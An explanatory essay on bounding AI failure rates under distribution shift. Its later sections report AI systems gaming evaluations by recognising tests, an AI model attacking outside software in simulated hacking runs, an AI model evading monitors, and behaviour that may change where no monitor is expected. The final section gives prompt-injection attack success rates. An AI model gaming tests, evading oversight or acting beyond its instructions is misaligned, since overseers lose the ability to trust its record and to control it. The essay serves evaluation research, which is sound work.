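Two standard results limit how much a change of inputs can raise a failure rate *p*. The first uses the total variation distance δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the test and deployment distributions give to any one set of inputs. The inputs on which the network fails form such a set, so the failure rate in deployment is at most

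*p* + δ.

The second result uses a ratio. If no input is more than *w* times likelier in deployment than in testing, the same holds for the whole set of failures, and the failure rate is at most

*w* · *p*.

The specification for the earlier network, *y* = ReLU(*s*) − ReLU(*s* − 1) + 100 · ReLU(*s* − 1.99), allows *y* up to 1.5. When inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, the network fails on one in 80,000, so *p* is 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. If inputs in deployment are instead spread evenly over the small corner square where both lie between 0.99 and 1, the failures fill an eighth of that square. The failure rate is then 12.5 per cent, although the network has not changed.

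The test distribution gives the corner square a probability of 0.0001 and the deployment distribution gives it 1. That makes δ 0.9999, so the first bound is almost 1, which is too high to be useful. The ratio *w* is 10,000. Someone who knew *p* exactly could multiply it by *w* and get the correct answer, 12.5 per cent. But a tester who has seen 10,000 clean tests knows only that *p* is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying that limit by 10,000 gives 3, which is useless as an upper limit because no probability can exceed 1.

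Even a much smaller change leaves the tester's two bounds well above the true failure rate. If one deployment input in 100 comes from the corner square and the rest from the whole square, δ is about 0.01 and *w* about 101. The true failure rate is then 0.13 per cent, while the bounds are about 1 and 3 per cent. More tests without a failure would lower the second bound, but the first cannot fall below 1 per cent.

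The tester can carry over a bound of 3 in 10,000 by the first method only if they know that δ is no larger than 0.0003, which is hard to check. Suppose one real case in 10,000 is of a kind that the tests never include. Then δ is at least 0.0001, and the tester would have to look through about 30,000 real cases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of that kind.

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction weakens at the same rate. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if the distribution shifts by a total variation distance of ρ, coverage is at least 1 − α − ρ.

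The proof that this network's output never exceeds 2 in the square still holds if the distribution of inputs within the square changes. The limit does not hold outside the square, where *y* is 22 at the point (1.1, 1.1). A program can check whether each input lies in the square and reject it if not, but nobody can tell from a single input whether it came from the right distribution.

### Correcting for a known change

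If the user knows how the inputs have changed, they can adjust the sample to match. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, do this for conformal prediction, which ordinarily takes its limit from a sorted list of past scores:

1. Give each past case a weight *w*(*x*), the number of times likelier its input is in deployment than in the test. Give the new case a weight in the same way.
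2. Divide every weight by the total, so that they sum to 1.
3. Starting from the smallest score, add up the weights until the sum reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the limit.

The new case's score is still unknown, so its weight counts as if that score were higher than all the others. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary method.

Suppose a hospital tested a network on 900 adults and 100 children, and a clinic where half the patients are children wants to use it. To match the clinic's mix, each adult gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 (about 0.56) and each child a weight of 0.5/0.1 (5). The limit now depends heavily on the 100 children, so the sample is less informative than 1,000 equally weighted patients would be. A common formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 360 patients.

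Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. Across 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary intervals contained it 90.2 per cent of the time when the distribution of inputs had not changed. When the experimenters picked test cases unevenly to imitate a change in the inputs, that figure fell to 82.2 per cent. Weighting raised it to 90.8 per cent, but the result varied more from split to split because weighting reduced the effective sample size.

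The experimenters knew the weights exactly because they had created the change. A clinic would have to estimate them, and Tibshirani and colleagues think it could do so from a large set of new inputs, even without the right answers. Two further premises are harder to check. The relation between inputs and right answers must stay the same, so that a shadow on a scan still means what it used to mean. Every input in deployment must also be one that could have appeared in the test, because past cases can't represent any other kind.

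In the unit square example, if deployment moves to the corner square, every test input outside the corner gets zero weight, so only about one of 10,000 random test inputs has any weight. The new case then has about half the total weight, and the method fails safely by giving no finite limit. A 95 per cent limit requires at least 19 test inputs in the corner, which would take about 190,000 tests.

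Other methods need different knowledge:

- *Label shift.* The mix of right answers changes, for instance because flu becomes more common, but each illness looks the same as before. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) handles this with weights too, and the user needs to know how the mix has changed.
- *Gradual drift.* *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes giving recent cases more weight when nobody can describe the drift. For changes like this, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) cites a theorem that limits the loss of coverage by a weighted total variation distance. To turn that into a number, the user still has to limit how fast things drift.
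- *New inputs without answers.* Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the classifier's own guesses in place of the missing labels. Their guarantee requires a limit on how far the features of each class have moved, and in their experiments the method returned larger sets of labels.
- *Feedback.* Standard weighting assumes that the new distribution does not depend on the data already collected. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) deals with cases where it does, as when a system's past results decide which inputs it receives next.

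One can also adjust the limit continually as the true answers become known. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that this restored average coverage on business data from the COVID-19 pandemic but made the prediction sets much less informative. Two standard tests for a change in distribution detected one on every task, whether it had ruined the predictions or barely affected them. Detecting a change this way is a reason to collect new labelled cases, but it doesn't show whether the old guarantee has failed.

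### Which past cases count

Before test cases can be weighted, someone has to choose which features of a case matter. Suppose a network has read 10,000 scans without an error. A hundred of them came from children, and three of those children were scanned on a new machine. The next patient is a child on the new machine. Depending on which past cases are treated as relevant, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is correctly calculated as 0.03 per cent (all the scans), 3 per cent (the children's scans) or 63 per cent (the three from the new machine).

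Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach observed that any single event belongs to many classes, and its probability may differ depending on which one is used. *Computing Reference Classes* (2013) describes his rule as using the narrowest class for which adequate statistics exist. Three scans are too few, so following the rule would probably mean using the hundred children. But that ignores the new machine, which may be all that matters.

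The problem has practical consequences in medicine. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reports that valid methods of predicting risk can give very different figures for the same patient because they use different risk factors. He concludes that a patient has no unique risk. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), by contrast, suggests that a physical theory could settle which class is correct, though people may be unable to find out which one it is.

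*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this isn't really a problem, since users can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets they care about. (A method is calibrated on a set if, for example, about 10 per cent of the cases in that set that it rates at 10 per cent risk turn out badly.) This is good advice for a hospital that cares about children and has plenty of children's scans, but it doesn't help with the new machine, because three scans are far too few to check calibration. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) argues that data can refute a model whose average prediction for a large class is wrong, even though nobody can measure an individual's probability.

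Retraining a network raises the same question, since someone has to decide whether the old version's record is evidence about the new one. A proof about every input in a domain reaches its conclusion without a reference class, but applying the proof requires empirical premises, and many of these still depend on which past cases are chosen as evidence.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model, unlike a scanner, might behave differently when it is being tested, because the wording of a test can reveal that it is one. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

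In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 model increasingly mentioned being in an alignment test during a stage of capabilities training that came before any safety training. Its written reasoning mentioned this in 2 per cent of samples from alignment tests at the start of the stage and 20.6 per cent by the end. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) adds that the figure stayed at zero on capability tests. Broader reasoning about how something outside the task might grade or monitor the model increased on both kinds of test.

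A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so what it writes gives only a lower limit on what it recognises. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked models directly whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family. The real transcripts came from public sources, so they may not resemble any one company's traffic.

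The system cards that developers publish with new models show the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's measure of how often a model mentions being tested. But Anthropic warned in the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the newer model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. In June 2026 Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". It also reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had.

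OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra rarely misbehaved in tests by Apollo Research. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given this awareness and only three days of testing.

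Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated hacking exercises that seemed to have internet access. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws that revealed this. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, these results are weak evidence of how it would behave on real networks. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before acting outside their instructions.

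A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, and another that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. However, researchers found that o3's awareness of being tested did influence how often it misbehaved. In one test that tempts a model to falsify a log, the share of samples containing reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between the end of capability training and release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

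### Why more of the same tests do not help

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and misbehaves 1 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises every test, it will pass them all, whether there are 10,000 or 10 million. That result is equally likely whether the failure rate in use is 1 per cent or zero, so its strength as evidence is exactly 0 on Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure. If the model recognises 99 per cent of the tests, it will fail about one in 10,000, a hundredth of the rate in use, and further tests will only give a more precise estimate of that lower rate.

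The bound *p* + δ applies here too. If a detector flags a larger share of tests than of real conversations, δ is at least the difference between the two shares. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues ran such a detector at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations it had produced in real use, in ordinary tests, and in a simulation of real use. Separate monitors checked its reasoning for mentions of an alignment test and for reasoning about oversight in general.

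| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

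For every ordinary test, the detector's results put δ above 0.9, so the bound cannot support any useful claim about real use. Most of the clues were crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The detector found almost no difference between simulated and real use, although a better detector might find one.

### Tests built from real conversations

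The simulation in the table starts from a random sample of real conversations between an earlier model and users who allow OpenAI to use their data. It cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. A grading program then counts the failures. The tester doesn't have to guess what people will ask, and the count is a forecast that anyone with access to traffic after release can check.

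Williams and colleagues used simulation to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. In 13 comparisons between models, all of content that OpenAI disallows, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts from simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of these, and forecasts from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. But overall, simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

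Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, and comparatively few came from changes in what people asked. Engineers may be able to fix the software differences, but changes in what people ask could become a bigger problem when a new model attracts new uses. People make some requests only once a model can fulfil them, and old conversations don't include those. Rare failures are also hard to catch, since a simulation of a million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

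Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. OpenAI has another language model imitate the results of those actions. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal programming tasks this way and found serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 and by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. The reduction in serious misbehaviour was 53 per cent across all tasks and 57 per cent when tasks in which either model showed this awareness were excluded. This makes it less likely that awareness expressed in the reasoning explains the improvement, but unwritten awareness could still explain it.

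Monitoring after release removes the need to imitate deployment, since every case is a real one. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra in which the model operates tools. It has also turned failures seen in use into new tests, and reports that a model which improved on those tests behaved more safely in production. But monitoring comes too late to prevent the first failure, and it can count only the failures it catches. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers instructed it to. A model could also behave well only where it expects a monitor, so its behaviour would differ between monitored and unmonitored use, just as it can differ between tests and deployment.

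### Users who search for failures

Attackers don't draw their inputs from a distribution that anyone can sample in advance. An attacker who submits the point (1, 1) to the unit-square network every time makes δ equal to 1 and leaves no finite *w*, so neither bound helps. The risk from such a user depends on whether they can find a failing input with the time and attempts they have, rather than on the average over ordinary inputs.

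A high success rate per query can still give poor protection against repeated attacks. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. If each attempt independently had the remaining 0.21 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker who learns from each failure could do better, though some targets may resist any number of attempts.

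Testers can measure this more directly by fixing the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 selected prompt injections to estimate how often an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once. The estimates were 8.5 per cent against Astra and 27 per cent against Sol. For attacks that unfold over several messages, OpenAI likewise counts Astra as successful only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

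These figures depend on the attackers as well as the model. OpenAI kept some of its automated attackers out of Astra's training and tested the model against them, which is a good check that it has not just learned to resist familiar attacks. But applying the results to next year's attackers requires another choice of reference class, and those attackers will know which attacks failed. Once one of them publishes a prompt that works, thousands of others can copy it, and a failure that was one in a billion among ordinary users can quickly become common.
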